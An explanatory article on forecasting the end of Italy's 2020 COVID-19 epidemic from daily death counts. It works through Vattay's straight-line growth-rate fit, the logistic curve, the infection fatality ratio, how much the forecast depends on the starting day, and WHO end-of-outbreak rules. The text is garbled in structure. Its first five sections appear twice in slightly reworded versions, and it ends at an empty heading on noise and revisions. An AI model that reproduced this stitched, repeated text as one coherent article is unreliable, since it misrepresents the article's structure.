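# Forecasting an epidemic's end from early death counts, and how a structural break defeats the forecast

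## What a death count can say about an epidemic

*Predicting the Ultimate Outcome of the COVID-19 Outbreak in Italy* (Vattay, 2020) forecast in mid-March that the disease would kill about 6,000 Italians and that the crisis would end before 15 April. The Italian Ministry of Health (2020) had already counted 6,077 deaths by 23 March, and the toll kept rising after 15 April.

Forecasts of this kind need only a daily count of deaths and a curve. The forecaster measures how fast the total is growing, assumes that growth will keep slowing as it has so far, and works out when it will reach zero. The calculation uses no information about the virus, the hospitals or the population. Whether this can work depends on how closely deaths follow infections, most of which nobody observes.

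### Daily deaths, cumulative deaths and the growth rate

Health authorities usually publish two figures: the deaths reported since the last bulletin (daily deaths) and all the deaths reported since the outbreak began (cumulative deaths, N). Dividing the first by the second gives the growth rate, λ:

λ = (N today − N yesterday) / N today

Here are ten days of an invented outbreak.

| Day | New deaths | Cumulative deaths (N) | Growth rate (λ) |
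|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 256 | 20% |
| 2 | 64 | 320 | 20% |
| 3 | 80 | 400 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 500 | 20% |
| 5 | 125 | 625 | 20% |
| 6 | 137 | 762 | 18% |
| 7 | 145 | 907 | 16% |
| 8 | 148 | 1,055 | 14% |
| 9 | 144 | 1,199 | 12% |
| 10 | 133 | 1,332 | 10% |

For the first five days the growth rate stays at 20%. Because λ is the day's new deaths divided by that day's total, each total is 1.25 times the previous day's. This growth is exponential, meaning that the total is multiplied by the same factor over equal periods, so the number of new deaths keeps rising even though the rate is constant. The total doubles in a little over three days. Vattay found similar growth in Italy, where λ was 20 to 30% a day from 25 February until about 9 March.

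The growth rate starts to fall on day 6, but daily deaths keep rising until day 8, by which time the growth rate has dropped from 20% to 14%. The growth rate is useful to a forecaster because it starts falling before daily deaths do. In the table it also falls steadily, by two percentage points for every 140 or so further deaths, so a forecaster could estimate the final death toll by extending that decline to zero.

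### Why growth slows

The textbook model of an epidemic's rise and fall is the SIR model, which goes back to a 1927 paper by W. O. Kermack and A. G. McKendrick. It divides a population into three groups: the susceptible, who can still catch the disease; the infected, who can pass it on; and the removed, who have recovered or died. People move through the groups in that order and never go back. The number of new infections each day depends on how many people are infected, how many contacts each has, how easily a contact transmits the disease, and what share of the people they meet are still susceptible. A fixed fraction of the infected recovers or dies each day.

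At the start of an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so each infected person causes about the same number of new infections and growth is exponential. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects under those conditions. Riccardo, Ajelli and colleagues (2020), in *Epidemiological characteristics of COVID-19 cases and estimates of the reproductive numbers*, estimated it at 2.96 for Lombardy, the region around Milan where the Italian epidemic first took hold, with infections doubling every 2.7 days. With an R0 of about three, one case leads to three more, then nine, then 27. Once people have gained immunity or changed their behaviour, epidemiologists use the net reproduction number, Rt, which is the same average under the conditions at a given time. When Rt drops below one, new infections decline.

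*Wrong but Useful* (Holmdahl and Buckee, 2020) describes two ways Rt can fall to one. Enough people may become immune. With an R0 of three and unchanged habits, this happens when two thirds of the population are immune, because two of the three people each case would have infected can no longer catch the disease. Or people may reduce their contacts, which slows the spread but leaves nearly everyone still susceptible.

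In Italy, infections fell because people had fewer contacts, not because too few susceptible people were left. Istat (2020), the national statistics institute, estimated from a survey that 1.48 million people, 2.5% of the population, carried antibodies to the virus. The survey left out people living in institutions and collected fewer than half of the 150,000 samples its organisers wanted. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, worked backwards from deaths to estimate that 4.6% had been infected by 4 May. Both estimates are far below the level at which a shortage of susceptible people could stop the disease. Guzzetta, Riccardo and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of a Nationwide Lockdown on SARS-CoV-2 Transmissibility, Italy*, estimated that the average Rt across the regions fell from 2.03 on 10 March to 0.88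 on 25 March and was 0.76 over the next three weeks.

The meaning of a "final" death toll depends on why the epidemic stops. If it runs out of susceptible people, the size of that population sets the limit, but if it stops because people stay at home, the limit holds only while they stay there. Vattay likewise warned in a second paper in April, *Forecasting the outcome and estimating the epidemic model parameters* (2020), that the epidemic could change course once social distancing ended.

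China began to restrict movement in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei Province, on 23 January 2020. (Vattay's first paper places 24 January three days after the lockdown, but it was one day after.) Italy introduced its measures in stages, starting on 23 February, when it sealed off eleven northern municipalities. It closed schools nationwide in the first week of March. On 8 March the Italian government (2020) issued a decree restricting movement in Lombardy and a list of other provinces, and a day later it extended the measures to the whole country. A further decree on 11 March shut restaurants and most shops. Studies of the Italian lockdown therefore don't all use the same start date. Vattay counts from 9 March, and Guzzetta and colleagues count from 11 March.

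### From infections to deaths

The SIR model describes infections, and the forecaster has deaths. The link between them is the infection fatality ratio (f), which is deaths divided by all infections, including those that no test ever picked up. Leaving aside the delay between catching the disease and dying of it,

deaths = f × infections

The case fatality ratio, which people often confuse with f, divides deaths by confirmed cases only and can be very different from f. Riccardo and colleagues counted 10,943 deaths among 98,716 confirmed Italian cases up to 31 March, a case fatality ratio of 11.1%. WHO's *Estimating mortality from COVID-19* (2020) puts f at roughly 0.5 to 1%, based on antibody surveys. Most of the difference comes from infected people who had mild or no symptoms and never took a test.

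Suppose f is 1%. Then 1,000 deaths correspond to 100,000 infections. If f is 0.5%, the same deaths correspond to 200,000. In March 2020 nobody could say with confidence which was nearer the truth, and it may seem that this alone should have sunk any forecast built on deaths. It doesn't, and the reason is simple algebra. Write I for cumulative infections and put f × I in place of N in the growth rate:

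λ = (f × I today − f × I yesterday) / (f × I today) = (I today − I yesterday) / I today

If the ratio f stays constant, it cancels out of the growth rate. Deaths then grow at exactly the rate at which infections grew some time earlier, and the forecaster doesn't need to know f. Consistent undercounting cancels out too. If officials always miss a third of deaths, the growth rate is still correct. *Forecasting the outcome* rests on the hope that authorities count deaths consistently, even if their totals are open to dispute.

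*Spatial-SIR with Network Structure and Behavior* (2021) uses the same shortcut, tuning a simulated epidemic so that its infections grow as fast as Lombardy's deaths did over the first 35 days. According to a footnote, this is legitimate if the fatality rate and the average lag between infection and death are constant.

A change in f, the share of infections that end in death, can look like a change in how fast an epidemic is spreading. Suppose an outbreak has had 100,000 infections and 1,000 deaths so far, and the next day brings the deaths that result from another 10,000 infections. If f is still 1%, there are 100 new deaths and the growth rate is 9.1%. If f has doubled to 2% for the new infections, there are 200 new deaths and the growth rate is 16.7%. The epidemic then seems to have sped up on the forecaster's plot, although it has spread no faster. A falling f makes an epidemic look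 as if it were dying out sooner than it is.

The first reason to expect f to change is the age of the people infected. Imperial College London's COVID-19 team found that the risk of death doubles with about every eight years of life (Van Elsland, 2020). In *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality ratio and associated risk factors, Italy*, Poletti, Tirani and colleagues (2020) estimated f in Lombardy at 0.43% for people under 70 and 10.5% for people aged 70 and over. If the virus reached a few more care homes, the older group's share of infections could rise from 10% to 15%, which would raise the overall ratio by about a third, from 1.4% to 1.9%.

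Medical care affects the risk of death too. Poletti and colleagues also found that this risk was 62% lower in clusters of infection detected after 16 March than in earlier ones. They suspect that overstretched hospitals and limited knowledge of treatment had made the early weeks deadlier. The estimate is based on only 62 deaths, and its confidence interval runs from 31% to 80%, so the size of the drop is quite uncertain. But even a 31% drop is a large change in a quantity held fixed in the algebra above.

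### Why forecasters preferred deaths to confirmed cases

Confirmed cases were far more numerous than deaths and arrived sooner, but they also depend on a multiplier, the share of infections that tests detect, and that share was unstable in early 2020. Most countries at first had so few tests, Flaxman and colleagues note, that they kept them for the severely ill and for high-risk groups, and the rules kept changing afterwards. Suppose 6,000 people catch the disease every day and testing finds one in twelve of them. The daily count is then 500 cases. If laboratories expand and find one in six, the count rises to 1,000, and the epidemic appears to have doubled even though infections have held steady.

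Italy greatly expanded its testing during the epidemic, but the antibody survey still implied that six times as many people had come into contact with the virus as the official case count recorded (ANSA, 2020). Tighter testing can make infections appear to grow more slowly than they do. Wistuba, Mayr and Staerk (2022), in *Estimating the course of the COVID-19 pandemic in Germany*, estimated from deaths that infections kept rising until a stricter lockdown in December 2020. Estimates from confirmed cases had suggested that infections were levelling off in November after a partial lockdown, but Germany had made its testing criteria more stringent in the meantime.

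Hospital admissions have a similar flaw. *Quantifying social distancing arising from pandemic influenza*, a study from well before COVID-19, relies on deaths because hospitals were overloaded and admissions underestimated the spread.

Using deaths was therefore a bet that f would vary less than the share of infections that tests detect. I think most epidemiologists would have made the same bet in March 2020.

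## What a death count can say about an epidemic

In *Predicting the Ultimate Outcome of the COVID-19 Outbreak in Italy*, the physicist Gábor Vattay (2020) forecast in mid-March that the disease would kill about 6,000 people in Italy and that the crisis would end before 15 April. The forecast failed. The Italian Ministry of Health (2020) counted 6,077 deaths on 23 March, and the toll had reached about 24,600 by 21 April, according to *The first 8 weeks of the Austrian SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*.

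This kind of forecast needs only a daily count of deaths and a curve. The forecaster measures how fast the total is growing, assumes that growth will keep slowing as it has so far, and calculates when it will reach zero. The calculation uses no information about the virus, the hospitals or the population. Whether this can work depends on how closely deaths follow infections, most of which go unobserved.

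### Daily deaths, cumulative deaths and the growth rate

Health authorities usually publish two figures: the deaths reported since the last bulletin (daily deaths) and all the deaths reported since the outbreak began (cumulative deaths, N). Dividing the first by the second gives the growth rate, λ:

λ = (N today − N yesterday) / N today

The table follows an invented outbreak for ten days.

| Day | New deaths | Cumulative deaths (N) | Growth rate (λ) |
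|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 256 | 20% |
| 2 | 64 | 320 | 20% |
| 3 | 80 | 400 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 500 | 20% |
| 5 | 125 | 625 | 20% |
| 6 | 137 | 762 | 18% |
| 7 | 145 | 907 | 16% |
| 8 | 148 | 1,055 | 14% |
| 9 | 144 | 1,199 | 12% |
| 10 | 133 | 1,332 | 10% |

For the first five days the growth rate stays at 20%, and each day's total is 1.25 times the previous day's. The factor is 1.25 rather than 1.20 because λ is the day's new deaths divided by that day's total, not the previous day's. This growth is exponential, meaning that the total is multiplied by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so the number of new deaths keeps rising while the rate stays constant. The total doubles in a little over three days. Vattay found similar growth in Italy, where deaths rose by 20 to 30% a day on this measure from 25 February until about 9 March.

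The growth rate starts to fall on day 6, but daily deaths keep rising until day 8, by which time the growth rate has dropped from 20% to 14%. The growth rate appeals to forecasters because it starts falling before daily deaths do. In the table it also falls steadily, by two percentage points for every 140 or so further deaths, and extending that decline to zero would give a final death toll.

### Why growth slows

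The textbook account of an epidemic's rise and fall is the SIR model, which goes back to a 1927 paper by W. O. Kermack and A. G. McKendrick. It sorts a population into three groups: the susceptible, who can still catch the disease; the infected, who can pass it on; and the removed, who have recovered or died and can no longer catch or spread it. People move through the groups only in that order. The number of new infections each day depends on the number of infected people, how many contacts each of them has, how easily a contact transmits the disease, and what share of those contacts are still susceptible. A fixed fraction of the infected recovers or dies each day.

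At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so each infected person causes about the same number of new infections and growth is exponential. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects under those conditions. *Epidemiological characteristics of COVID-19 cases and estimates of the reproductive numbers* (Riccardo, Ajelli and colleagues, 2020) estimates R0 at 2.96 for Lombardy, the region around Milan where the Italian epidemic first took hold, with the epidemic doubling every 2.7 days. With an R0 of about three, one case leads to three new cases, then nine, then 27. Once immunity or a change in behaviour has set in, epidemiologists use the net reproduction number, Rt, which is the same average under current conditions. When Rt drops below one, new infections decline.

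*Wrong but Useful* (Holmdahl and Buckee, 2020) describes two ways Rt can fall to one. The disease may have too few susceptible people left to keep growing. If R0 is three and people don't change their habits, this happens when two thirds of the population are immune, because two of the three people a case would have infected are then immune. Or people may cut their contacts, which slows the disease but leaves nearly everyone still susceptible.

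In Italy, the epidemic slowed in spring 2020 because people had fewer contacts. Istat (2020), the national statistics institute, estimated from a survey that 1.48 million people, 2.5% of the population, had antibodies to the virus. The survey left out people living in institutions, and the news agency ANSA (2020) reported that it reached fewer than half of the 150,000 people its organisers wanted. *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020) gives a higher estimate, inferred from deaths, of 4.6% infected by 4 May. Both estimates are far below the level at which a shortage of susceptible people could stop the disease. Rt nevertheless fell steeply that spring. *Impact of a Nationwide Lockdown on SARS-CoV-2 Transmissibility, Italy* (Guzzetta, Riccardo and colleagues, 2021) estimates that its average across the regions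 was 2.03 on 10 March, 0.88 on 25 March and 0.76 over the three weeks after that.

The meaning of a "final" death toll therefore depends on why the epidemic stops. If it runs out of susceptible people, the size of the susceptible population limits the toll, but if it stops because people stay at home, the limit lasts only as long as they do. Vattay also warned in a second paper that April, *Forecasting the outcome and estimating the epidemic model parameters* (2020), that the epidemic could change course once social distancing ended.

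China began to restrict movement in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei Province, on 23 January 2020. (Vattay's first paper places 24 January three days after the lockdown, but it was one day after.) Italy introduced its restrictions in stages, sealing off eleven northern municipalities on 23 February and closing schools nationwide in the first week of March. On 8 March the Italian government (2020) issued a decree restricting movement in Lombardy and other provinces, and a day later it extended the measures to the whole country. A further decree on 11 March shut restaurants and most shops. Studies therefore date the Italian lockdown differently, with Vattay counting from 9 March and Guzzetta and colleagues from 11 March.

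### From infections to deaths

The SIR model describes infections, and the forecaster has deaths. The link between them is the infection fatality ratio (f), which is deaths divided by all infections, including those that no test ever picked up. Leaving aside the delay between catching the disease and dying of it,

deaths = f × infections

People often confuse f with the case fatality ratio, which divides deaths by confirmed cases only and can be much higher. Riccardo and colleagues counted 10,943 deaths among 98,716 confirmed Italian cases up to 31 March, a case fatality ratio of 11.1%. WHO's *Estimating mortality from COVID-19* (2020) puts f at roughly 0.5 to 1%, based on antibody surveys. Much of the difference comes from infected people with mild or no symptoms who never took a test.

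Suppose f is 1%. Then 1,000 deaths correspond to 100,000 infections. If f is 0.5%, the same deaths correspond to 200,000. In March 2020 nobody could say with confidence which was nearer the truth, and it may seem that this alone should have sunk any forecast built on deaths. It doesn't, and the reason is simple algebra. Write I for cumulative infections and put f × I in place of N in the growth rate:

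λ = (f × I today − f × I yesterday) / (f × I today) = (I today − I yesterday) / I today

As long as the fatality ratio f and the delay between infection and death stay the same, deaths grow at the rate at which infections grew some time earlier, so the forecaster doesn't need to know f. The growth rate is also correct if officials consistently miss the same share of deaths, such as a third. Vattay's April paper rests on a similar hope, that authorities count deaths consistently even if their totals are open to dispute.

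Other researchers have used the same shortcut. *Spatial-SIR with Network Structure and Behavior* (2021) tunes its simulated epidemic so that infections grow as fast as Lombardy's deaths did over the first 35 days. The shortcut requires a constant fatality rate and a constant average lag between infection and death, as the paper notes in a footnote.

A change in f, the fraction of infections that end in death, changes the growth rate of deaths even if the disease spreads no faster. If an outbreak has had 100,000 infections and 1,000 deaths, and the next day brings the deaths from another 10,000 infections, an f of 1% gives 100 new deaths. The growth rate, measured as new deaths divided by the new total, is then 9.1%. If f has doubled to 2% for the new infections, there are 200 new deaths and the growth rate is 16.7%, so the epidemic seems to have sped up on the forecaster's plot. A falling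 f has the opposite effect and makes an epidemic look closer to its end than it is.

Age alone gives good reason to expect such movement. Researchers at Imperial College London found that the risk of death doubles with about every eight years of age (Van Elsland, 2020). In *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality ratio and associated risk factors, Italy*, Poletti, Tirani and colleagues (2020) estimated f in Lombardy at 0.43% for people under 70 and 10.5% for everyone older. With those estimates, if the older group's share of infections rises from 10% to 15%, the overall ratio rises by about a third, from about 1.4% to 1.9%, even if the virus and patient care stay the same.

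The risk of death can also change with the quality of care. Poletti and colleagues found that it was 62% lower in clusters of infection detected after 16 March than in earlier ones. They suspect that overstretched hospitals and limited knowledge of treatment had made the early weeks deadlier. The size of the drop is quite uncertain, because the sample contained only 62 deaths and the confidence interval runs from 31 to 80%. But even a 31% drop is a large change in a quantity that is held constant in the algebra above.

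### Why forecasters preferred deaths to confirmed cases

Confirmed cases were the more obvious data because they were far more numerous than deaths and arrived sooner. But they also depend on a multiplier, the share of infections that tests detect, and that share was unstable in early 2020. Flaxman and colleagues note that most countries at first had so few tests that they kept them for the severely ill and for high-risk groups, and the rules kept changing afterwards. Suppose 6,000 people catch the disease every day and tests detect one in twelve of them, giving 500 reported cases. If laboratories then expand and detect one in six, reported cases double to 1,000 even though the number of daily infections hasn't changed.

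Stricter testing criteria can make case counts understate an epidemic's growth. In November 2020, estimates from confirmed cases suggested that German infections were levelling off after a partial lockdown. Retrospective estimates from deaths in *Estimating the course of the COVID-19 pandemic in Germany* (Wistuba, Mayr and Staerk, 2022) showed infections still rising until a second lockdown in December. The paper connects the discrepancy with stricter testing criteria.

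Hospital admissions have a similar flaw. *Quantifying social distancing arising from pandemic influenza*, a study from well before COVID-19, relied on deaths because admissions understated the spread once hospitals were overloaded.

Using deaths therefore relied on the assumption that f would vary less than the share of infections that tests detect. That was reasonable, but death counts miss some victims, especially early ones and people who die outside hospital. Their main drawback is that they lag behind infections. Flaxman and colleagues write that, even with complete data, their method can fully identify trends in infections only as they stood two to three weeks earlier.

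In the Italian forecast, Vattay drew a line through the growth rates from 9 March to about 17 March and attributed their decline to the lockdown. But with this lag of two to three weeks, most of the people who died in those days had caught the disease between about 17 February and 3 March, before either the Lombardy decree or the national one. If their deaths reflected a real slowdown in infections, something before the decrees must have caused it. One candidate is the quarantine around the worst-hit towns. The authorities were enforcing it when Rt in Lombardy began to fall on 24 February, according to Riccardo and colleagues.

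### Fitting a curve and modelling transmission

Holmdahl and Buckee divide COVID-19 models into two broad kinds. Forecasting models fit a line or curve to past counts and extend it, without representing how the disease spreads. Mechanistic models represent susceptible and infected people, their contacts and their recovery, so a modeller can explore what would happen if schools reopened or immunity faded. Holmdahl and Buckee consider curve fitting useful for a week or a few weeks ahead, but poorly suited to predicting when an epidemic will peak or whether it will come back.

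Vattay's March forecast was one of many curve fits. That same month, Morais (2020), in *Logistic approximations used to describe new outbreaks in the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, fitted deaths in several countries with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at a final total. For Italy, the fit gave a total of between 11,227 and 12,793 deaths. This was about twice Vattay's figure, which came from the same family of curves, but still far too low.

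The two approaches overlap, because both use only death counts and assume that a fixed share of infections end in death. Vattay's April paper starts from the SIR model, assumes a fixed ratio between deaths and removed people, and derives an equation in which cumulative deaths are the only variable. Flaxman and colleagues model transmission explicitly, but they need a value of f to infer infections from deaths, and they hold it fixed for each country. Because f appears in their model as a number, they could vary it and see how far the results moved. A forecaster who fits a straight line to growth rates can't run this check, because f has already cancelled out.

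## Fitting the straight line and reading off the total and the end date

Vattay's method is to compute the growth rate for each day, plot it against cumulative deaths, and choose the day from which the rate seems to fall in a straight line. The next steps are to fit a line to the points from that day on and extend it until the growth rate reaches zero. The number of deaths at that point is the final total, N∞. The horizontal axis shows deaths, not days, so finding the end date takes a further calculation.

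### From the daily bulletins to a final total

Italy published a new national death toll every evening. According to *Emergenza Coronavirus*, the Dipartimento della Protezione Civile's official data repository, the regions entered their figures by 4:30 p.m., the Health Ministry checked them within the hour, and the civil protection department released them at about 6 p.m.

| Date (March 2020) | New deaths | Cumulative deaths (N) | Two-day growth rate (λ) |
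|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | | 463 | |
| 10 | 168 | 631 | |
| 11 | 196 | 827 | 22.0% |
| 12 | 189 | 1,016 | 18.9% |
| 13 | 250 | 1,266 | 17.3% |
| 14 | 175 | 1,441 | 14.7% |
| 15 | 368 | 1,809 | 15.0% |
| 16 | 349 | 2,158 | 16.6% |
| 17 | 345 | 2,503 | 13.9% |

The first total comes from the Health Ministry's bulletin, *Covid-19* (2020). The rest come from news reports of the official figures: ANSA (2020) for 11 March; Baek's *Italy's COVID-19 Deaths Surpass 200 for the First Time in a Day* for 13 March; Daily Sabah's *Italy reports most coronavirus deaths in single day at 368* for 15 March; Daily Sabah (2020) for 16 March; and ANSA's *Coronavirus* (2020) for 17 March. Each report also gave the day's increase, so the totals for 10, 12 and 14 March can be found by subtracting that increase from the next day's total.

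Some deaths entered the count a day late, so Vattay averaged the growth rate over two days:

λ today = ½ × (N today − N two days ago) / N today

For 11 March this gives ½ × (827 − 463) / 827, or 22.0%.

Vattay started the linear regime on 9 March, at 463 deaths, and fitted a line with a downward slope of 4.05 × 10⁻⁵ per death. In other words, the growth rate falls by about four percentage points for every 1,000 further deaths. Extended backwards, the line meets the vertical axis at 0.243, or 24.3% a day. This intercept is λ0, the growth rate the line implies at zero deaths. Dividing it by the slope gives the point at which growth stops:

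N∞ = λ0 / slope = 0.243 / 0.0000405 = 6,000

Vattay's figure is 5,996, and the difference is due to rounding. Italy had counted 2,503 deaths by 17 March, so the line had to extend about 3,500 deaths beyond the last data point.

### Why a straight line gives a logistic curve

The justification for using a straight line is a Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a chosen point by its value, slope and bend there. Vattay treats the growth rate as a function of cumulative deaths, λ(N), and expands it around the final total. Growth stops at N∞, so λ(N∞) = 0 and the expansion starts with the slope:

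λ(N) ≈ λ′(N∞)(N − N∞) + ½ λ″(N∞)(N − N∞)² + …

Here λ′ is the slope of the growth rate at the final total and λ″ measures how much it bends. The slope is negative, because growth slows as deaths accumulate. Writing λ0 for −λ′(N∞) × N∞ and b for ½ λ″(N∞) × N∞² turns this into

λ(N) ≈ λ0(1 − N/N∞) + b(1 − N/N∞)² + …

If b is much smaller than λ0, the squared term and everything after it hardly matter, which leaves a straight line:

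λ(N) = λ0(1 − N/N∞)

The expansion is reliable only near the point around which it is made, the end of the epidemic, and the Italian data were far from it. By Vattay's own estimate of N∞, the fraction of deaths still to come, 1 − N/N∞, was 92% on 9 March and 58% on 17 March. If b were a fifth of λ0, the dropped term would be 18% as large as the retained term on 9 March and 12% as large on 17 March. The expansion therefore shows that the growth rate should follow a nearly straight line at the very end of an epidemic, but whether it does so in the first half has to be checked against the data.

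If the line does hold throughout, the rest follows exactly. The number of new deaths per day is the growth rate times the total, so

dN/dt = λ0 N (1 − N/N∞)

This is the logistic equation. The easiest way to see what it implies is to follow the ratio of deaths still to come to deaths so far, (N∞ − N)/N. Under the logistic equation this ratio shrinks by the same factor every day, e^(−λ0), where e is about 2.718. If N0 is the total on the starting day, the ratio begins at N∞/N0 − 1 and after t days is

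(N∞ − N)/N = (N∞/N0 − 1) e^(−λ0 t)

Solving for N gives the logistic curve:

N(t) = N∞ / [1 + (N∞/N0 − 1) e^(−λ0 t)]

With Vattay's numbers, about 12 deaths were still to come on 9 March for each one that had already occurred. This ratio falls by 22% a day and reaches one after 10.2 days, on 19 March, when the total is half of N∞. Daily deaths peak that day at λ0 × N∞ / 4, or 364. The curve of daily deaths is symmetric about its peak, so the decline takes as long as the rise.

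Official figures looked compatible with this when Vattay was writing. Italy reported 368, 349 and 345 deaths on 15, 16 and 17 March, as expected at the top of this curve.

The curve underestimates deaths, however. Starting from 463 deaths, it gives 2,212 for 17 March, when the official total was 2,503. Most of this gap arises because the logistic equation needs a continuous growth rate, but Vattay uses λ, which is lower when growth is fast. For example, a constant λ of 20% corresponds to a continuous rate of 22%. Calculating deaths one day at a time from the same straight line avoids this mismatch and gives 2,423. This correction leaves the final total at 5,996 and moves the end date by only a day or two.

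### Moving the starting day

The forecaster has to decide which points to include in the fit, and the choice is seldom clear from the plot. Vattay started Italy's line at the date of the lockdown, but started Hubei's about two weeks after its lockdown, when the growth rate had already dropped. The same delay in Italy would have put the start at around 22 March, three days after the date on the paper.

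The official series shows how much depends on this choice. The table below gives four ordinary least-squares fits, which minimize the sum of squared vertical distances between the line and the points. All four end on 17 March and use the two-day growth rates above.

| First growth rate in the fit | λ0 | Fall in growth rate per 1,000 deaths | Final total (N∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | 22.7% | 3.7 points | 6,180 |
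| 12 March | 20.2% | 2.4 points | 8,400 |
| 13 March | 18.1% | 1.4 points | 12,700 |
| 14 March | 15.6% | 0.3 points | 57,000 |

The fit from 11 March uses the totals from 9 March onwards and comes close to Vattay's. Leaving out its first point adds more than 2,000 deaths to the forecast, and leaving out the first three multiplies the forecast by nine. Averaging the rates matters much less. With single-day rates, the fit from 11 March forecasts 6,110 deaths instead of 6,180.

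The reason is visible in the growth rates, which fell from 22.0% on 11 March to 14.7% on 14 March and then stayed between 13.9% and 16.6%. Nearly all of the line's slope comes from those first few days. A forecaster who believed that the lockdown had started a steady decline would keep those days, while one who thought they belonged to an earlier phase would drop them and find almost no decline to extend. *A statistical theory of the strength of epidemics* reports that Italy had recorded 34,767 deaths by the end of June. That total lies between the last two forecasts in the table, but this does not support the method, which can give anything from 6,000 to 57,000 deaths on the same evening.

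One remedy is to try many starting days and average the results. *The COVID-19 pandemic* (Singer, 2020) did this for confirmed infections in the worst-affected countries. Singer fitted a logistic curve to the last five days of data, then to longer windows of up to 30 days, discarded any fit that put the end in the past or the final total below the current one, and averaged the rest. For the Italian deaths, requiring at least five points would exclude the fit from 14 March, and the other three average about 9,100. This average is less arbitrary than any single fit, but it doesn't show that every later start gave a higher total. With so few points, that rise could be chance, or it could mean that the straight line already no longer fit the data.

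### From the final total to an end date

A logistic curve approaches its final total without ever reaching it, so the forecaster has to say how close is close enough. Let p be the remaining share, the fraction of the final total still to come on the day the epidemic counts as over. On that day N = (1 − p)N∞, and the ratio of deaths to come to deaths so far is p/(1 − p), which for small p is very nearly p. Setting the shrinking ratio from the logistic curve equal to p gives

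(N∞/N0 − 1) e^(−λ0 t) = p

and taking logarithms gives the time to the end:

t = (1/λ0) [ln(N∞/N0 − 1) − ln p]

Divided by λ0, the first logarithm gives the time from the starting day to the halfway point, and the second gives the time from there to the end.

For Italy, Vattay took p = 0.015, because Hubei's toll on 17 March stood 1.5% below its own fitted total. Then

t = (1/0.243) × [ln(5,996/463 − 1) − ln 0.015] = (2.48 + 4.20) / 0.243 = 27.5 days

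Counted from the evening bulletin of 9 March, the forecast end date is early on 6 April. If the starting count of 463 were wrong by 10% either way and the line stayed the same, the date would move by less than half a day.

The choice of p affects the end date far more. Each tenfold cut in p delays it by (ln 10)/λ0 ≈ 2.3/λ0 days, which is 9.5 days for Italy. The forecast curve is the same in every row of this table.

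| Remaining share (p) | Deaths still to come | Deaths per day at that point | Days after 9 March | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 | 69 | 22.5 | 1 April |
| 1.5% | 90 | 22 | 27.5 | 6 April |
| 0.1% | 6 | 1.5 | 38.6 | 17 April |
| 0.01% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 48.1 | 26 April |

On 6 April, Vattay's date for the looser milestone, the forecast is still 22 deaths a day. Vattay placed a stricter milestone, p = 0.001, around 15 April, when Italy could probably lift part of the lockdown. The formula gives 17 April, two days later. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that the crisis will end before 15 April, and doesn't mention p.

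Two forecasts can also give similar end dates while defining the end differently. Singer expected Italy to reach the end on 18 April, give or take a day, close to Vattay's mid-April date. But Singer was counting infections, and set the end at 95% of the final total. Vattay's curve reaches 95% of its own final total on 1 April.

The starting day also affects the end date, through both λ0 and N∞. With p = 0.015, the four fits to the official series give end dates of 7 April, 12 April, 18 April and 4 May. The last two are only 16 days apart, even though one total is more than four times the other, because the formula uses the logarithm of N∞. The end date can therefore look fairly stable even when the fits barely constrain the death toll.

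### Official rules for declaring an outbreak over

Public health agencies define the end of an outbreak by the time since the last case. For Ebola, WHO's *Are the Ebola outbreaks in Nigeria and Senegal over?* (2014) requires 42 days without a new case, in a country that is actively searching for cases and has good laboratories to confirm them. That is twice the maximum incubation period, the longest time between catching the disease and falling ill, which is 21 days for Ebola. If the last known patient had infected someone unnoticed, that person would almost certainly have fallen ill within the first 21 days, and the remaining 21 days allow time for anyone that person infected to fall ill too.

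The 42-day countdown to declaring an Ebola outbreak over starts only after the last patient has tested negative twice and left care. When the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared the end of a nearly two-year outbreak in June 2020, WHO noted that more than 42 days had passed since that point. The rule was still in use on 27 August 2026, when the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Uganda ends Ebola outbreak following completion of 42-day countdown* (2026) announced the end of another outbreak. Xinhua's *WHO, Africa CDC declare end of Ebola outbreak in Uganda* (2026) reported 20 confirmed cases and two deaths in that outbreak.

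The same principle gives a shorter wait for diseases with a shorter incubation period. *Objective Determination of End of MERS Outbreak, South Korea, 2015* (Nishiura, Miyamatsu and Mizumoto, 2016) applies it to MERS, which is caused by another coronavirus. The longest incubation period for MERS is 14 days, so the wait is twice that, or 28 days. South Korea diagnosed its most recent case on 4 July 2015, so it could have declared the outbreak over on 2 August at the earliest.

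If Italy had followed Vattay's curve exactly and then applied a 28-day rule, it would have waited until at least 22 May, more than five weeks after the date in Vattay's abstract. The curve still predicts one more death as of 24 April, and the 28 days could start then only if the last patient died or recovered that day. The gap matters because when p is small but not zero, enough people can still be infected to restart the epidemic, even if the death toll is 99.9% complete. At an infection fatality ratio of 1%, the six deaths remaining on 17 April correspond to about 600 infections.

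A waiting period doesn't guarantee that an outbreak is over either. WHO declared Liberia free of Ebola in May 2015 under its 42-day rule, but the virus returned twice before WHO again declared the outbreak over in January 2016 (WHO, *Latest Ebola outbreak over in Liberia*, 2016). In *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak* (2020), Djaafara, Imai and colleagues tested the rule on simulated Ebola outbreaks and judged it too short and too sensitive to unreported cases. They propose a preliminary declaration 63 days after the last detected patient's symptoms began, followed by 90 days of closer surveillance.

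Other modellers would drop the fixed wait and estimate the probability that no further cases will occur. *Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration* describes this probability as an alternative basis for choosing the date. According to *Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data*, it varies with the reproduction number, the share of cases that go unreported, and how long the last known patient was ill before recovering or dying. Vattay's p is a fraction of a forecast total, so a p of 0.001 doesn't mean a one-in-a-thousand chance that the epidemic will continue.

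Researchers who look back at an epidemic can place its boundary at yet another date. *Normalized logistic wavelets* (2023) dates Italy's first wave of deaths from 28 February to 14 September 2020, a span of 200 days.

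## Noise, delays and revisions in the counts

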